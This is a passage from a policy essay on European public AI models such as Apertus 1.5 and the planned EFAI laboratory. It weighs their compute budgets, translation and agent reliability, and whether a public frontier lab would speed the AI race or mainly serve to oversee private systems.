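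| European data centres (proposal) | €100 billion | To 2030 | 55 days |

This comparison makes the task look harder than it is. The companies' figure includes data centres that run finished models for customers or rent out computing power, and training one model takes only a small part of it. The budgets of public projects often leave out the supercomputers they use, which governments have already paid for. At an assumed rent of $2–3 per processor hour, the 9 million hours allocated to Apertus 1.5 would cost $18–27 million. Alibaba, whose open-weight models outperform Apertus, is not one of the four companies.

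Processor hours allow a fairer comparison. The countries behind EFAI plan to provide 100 million hours a year for five years, 11 times the allocation for Apertus 1.5. OpenEuroLLM received 10 million processor hours, according to AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026). During the longest stage of training the larger Apertus 1.5 model, each processor performed about 257 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 100 million hours would provide about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, nine times the threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk.

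So European governments could train a very large model, at least on paper. But as Libnanews points out, the founders haven't said which machines will provide the computing hours, and a large training run needs thousands of processors in one place. EFAI also plans to divide its computing time among several projects. Even if it trained one very large model, it would have to pay to run that model for users and to train successors as often as companies do. A more realistic goal for existing public developers is to match the best fully open models, since OLMo 3 and K2-V2 beat Apertus in English and mathematics with less computing.

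### Can a weaker model be trustworthy?

People who want public developers to match the best commercial systems argue that a weak model can't be trustworthy. O'Neill counts competence as part of trustworthiness, and publishing the training data doesn't help a resident who misses a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake. A model also can't protect anyone if people don't use it. If staff find their office's own model useless, some will paste confidential papers into a commercial one.

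Others reply that many public tasks need a model that is good enough and open to inspection, not the best one available. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy told Swissinfo that his company uses Apertus "because it's a good model", not out of charity. By O'Neill's standard, a model can deserve trust for translation even if it doesn't for medical work.

The migration office in Ticino supports this second view. A local model that translates slightly less well than a commercial service can still protect people's privacy and spare staff the work of anonymising documents by hand. Xu and colleagues also tested translation on Swiss government texts. For the language pairs covered by both this test and their main translation test, the models ranked in the same order, so Apertus's strengths probably carry over to official documents.

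But the office still has to establish what translation quality is good enough in each language. When people rated translations from English into Ukrainian, the small Apertus model scored 82.7, against 87.7 for its predecessor and 89.6 for EuroLLM. For Turkish, it scored 75.7 and EuroLLM scored 84.0. An official who can't read Turkish won't notice if a fluent Italian translation drops a "not". The office could use Apertus to sort and summarise incoming papers, but a qualified translator should check any passage that may decide a case.

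An agent that books travel or submits forms for a user needs much higher reliability, because its mistakes can take effect before anyone sees them. They also accumulate over several steps. In one test, models had to choose the right function from several to carry out a real user's request. The larger Apertus 1.5 model succeeded 72.1% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 78.6%. If a task takes five such steps, each step succeeds independently and the agent can't correct its mistakes, the chances of completing it are:

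- Apertus: 0.721⁵ ≈ 19%
- Llama: 0.786⁵ ≈ 30%

Llama's 6.5-point lead on a single step makes it about one and a half times as likely as Apertus to finish the whole job, but neither model would be fit to do it unsupervised. A weak agent is untrustworthy even if its developer has documented it well. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't design the post-training for agents. They tested only single-turn requests, and Apertus can't use its thinking mode and outside tools together.

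The case for sufficient performance is therefore stronger when mistakes are easy to notice and reverse, and when the alternative would expose private data. Much public work meets these conditions, but the standard is likely to rise as offices come to expect software that completes whole tasks. A public model can also help protect people even if nobody uses it, because other developers can use its data. For example, OpenEuroLLM has released MixtureVitae, a training dataset that developers can use for free, even commercially, without adopting any of the consortium's models.

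### Would a public laboratory speed up the race?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to the news agency ANI. NDTV reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic earlier that month, warning that AI could kill all humans.

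European leaders have been talking about moving faster on AI. In Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026), President Emmanuel Macron says of the competition with the United States and China, "we can win this race and we want to win this race".

A public frontier laboratory could add to the pressure. Companies could cite it as a reason not to slow down, and any agreement on pace would need one more participant. If the laboratory published its methods, it would also help developers who had refused to join such an agreement. Governments that had spent billions on their own laboratory might be less willing to limit what laboratories can do.

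A public laboratory would probably have little effect on the leading companies' pace at first. Even the CERN for AI proposal would cost less than 2% as much per year as the four American companies plan to invest. But this shouldn't reassure its supporters much, because a laboratory too far behind to affect the leaders' pace would also fail to match their systems.

Their better reply is that governments need their own technical capacity to oversee private systems. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe will struggle to influence an industry located mostly elsewhere. The European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models itself, but doing this well requires computing power and people who understand how developers train the models. At the Paris conference where Macron spoke, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen complained that the United States and China had restricted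 access to advanced technologies over the past year.

This is a good argument for spending public money on expertise and evaluation, but a weaker one for building a rival to the best commercial models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests companies' most advanced models without training a competing model, although it relies on those companies for access. A public body that both competed with companies and judged their models would also have a conflict of interest.

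Some safety research may still need a public model near the frontier, since certain failures could appear only in very capable systems. A laboratory built for that purpose could promise to admit outside evaluators and follow any training limits that the leading companies accept. EFAI's founders have time to write these promises into its rules, because it is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.
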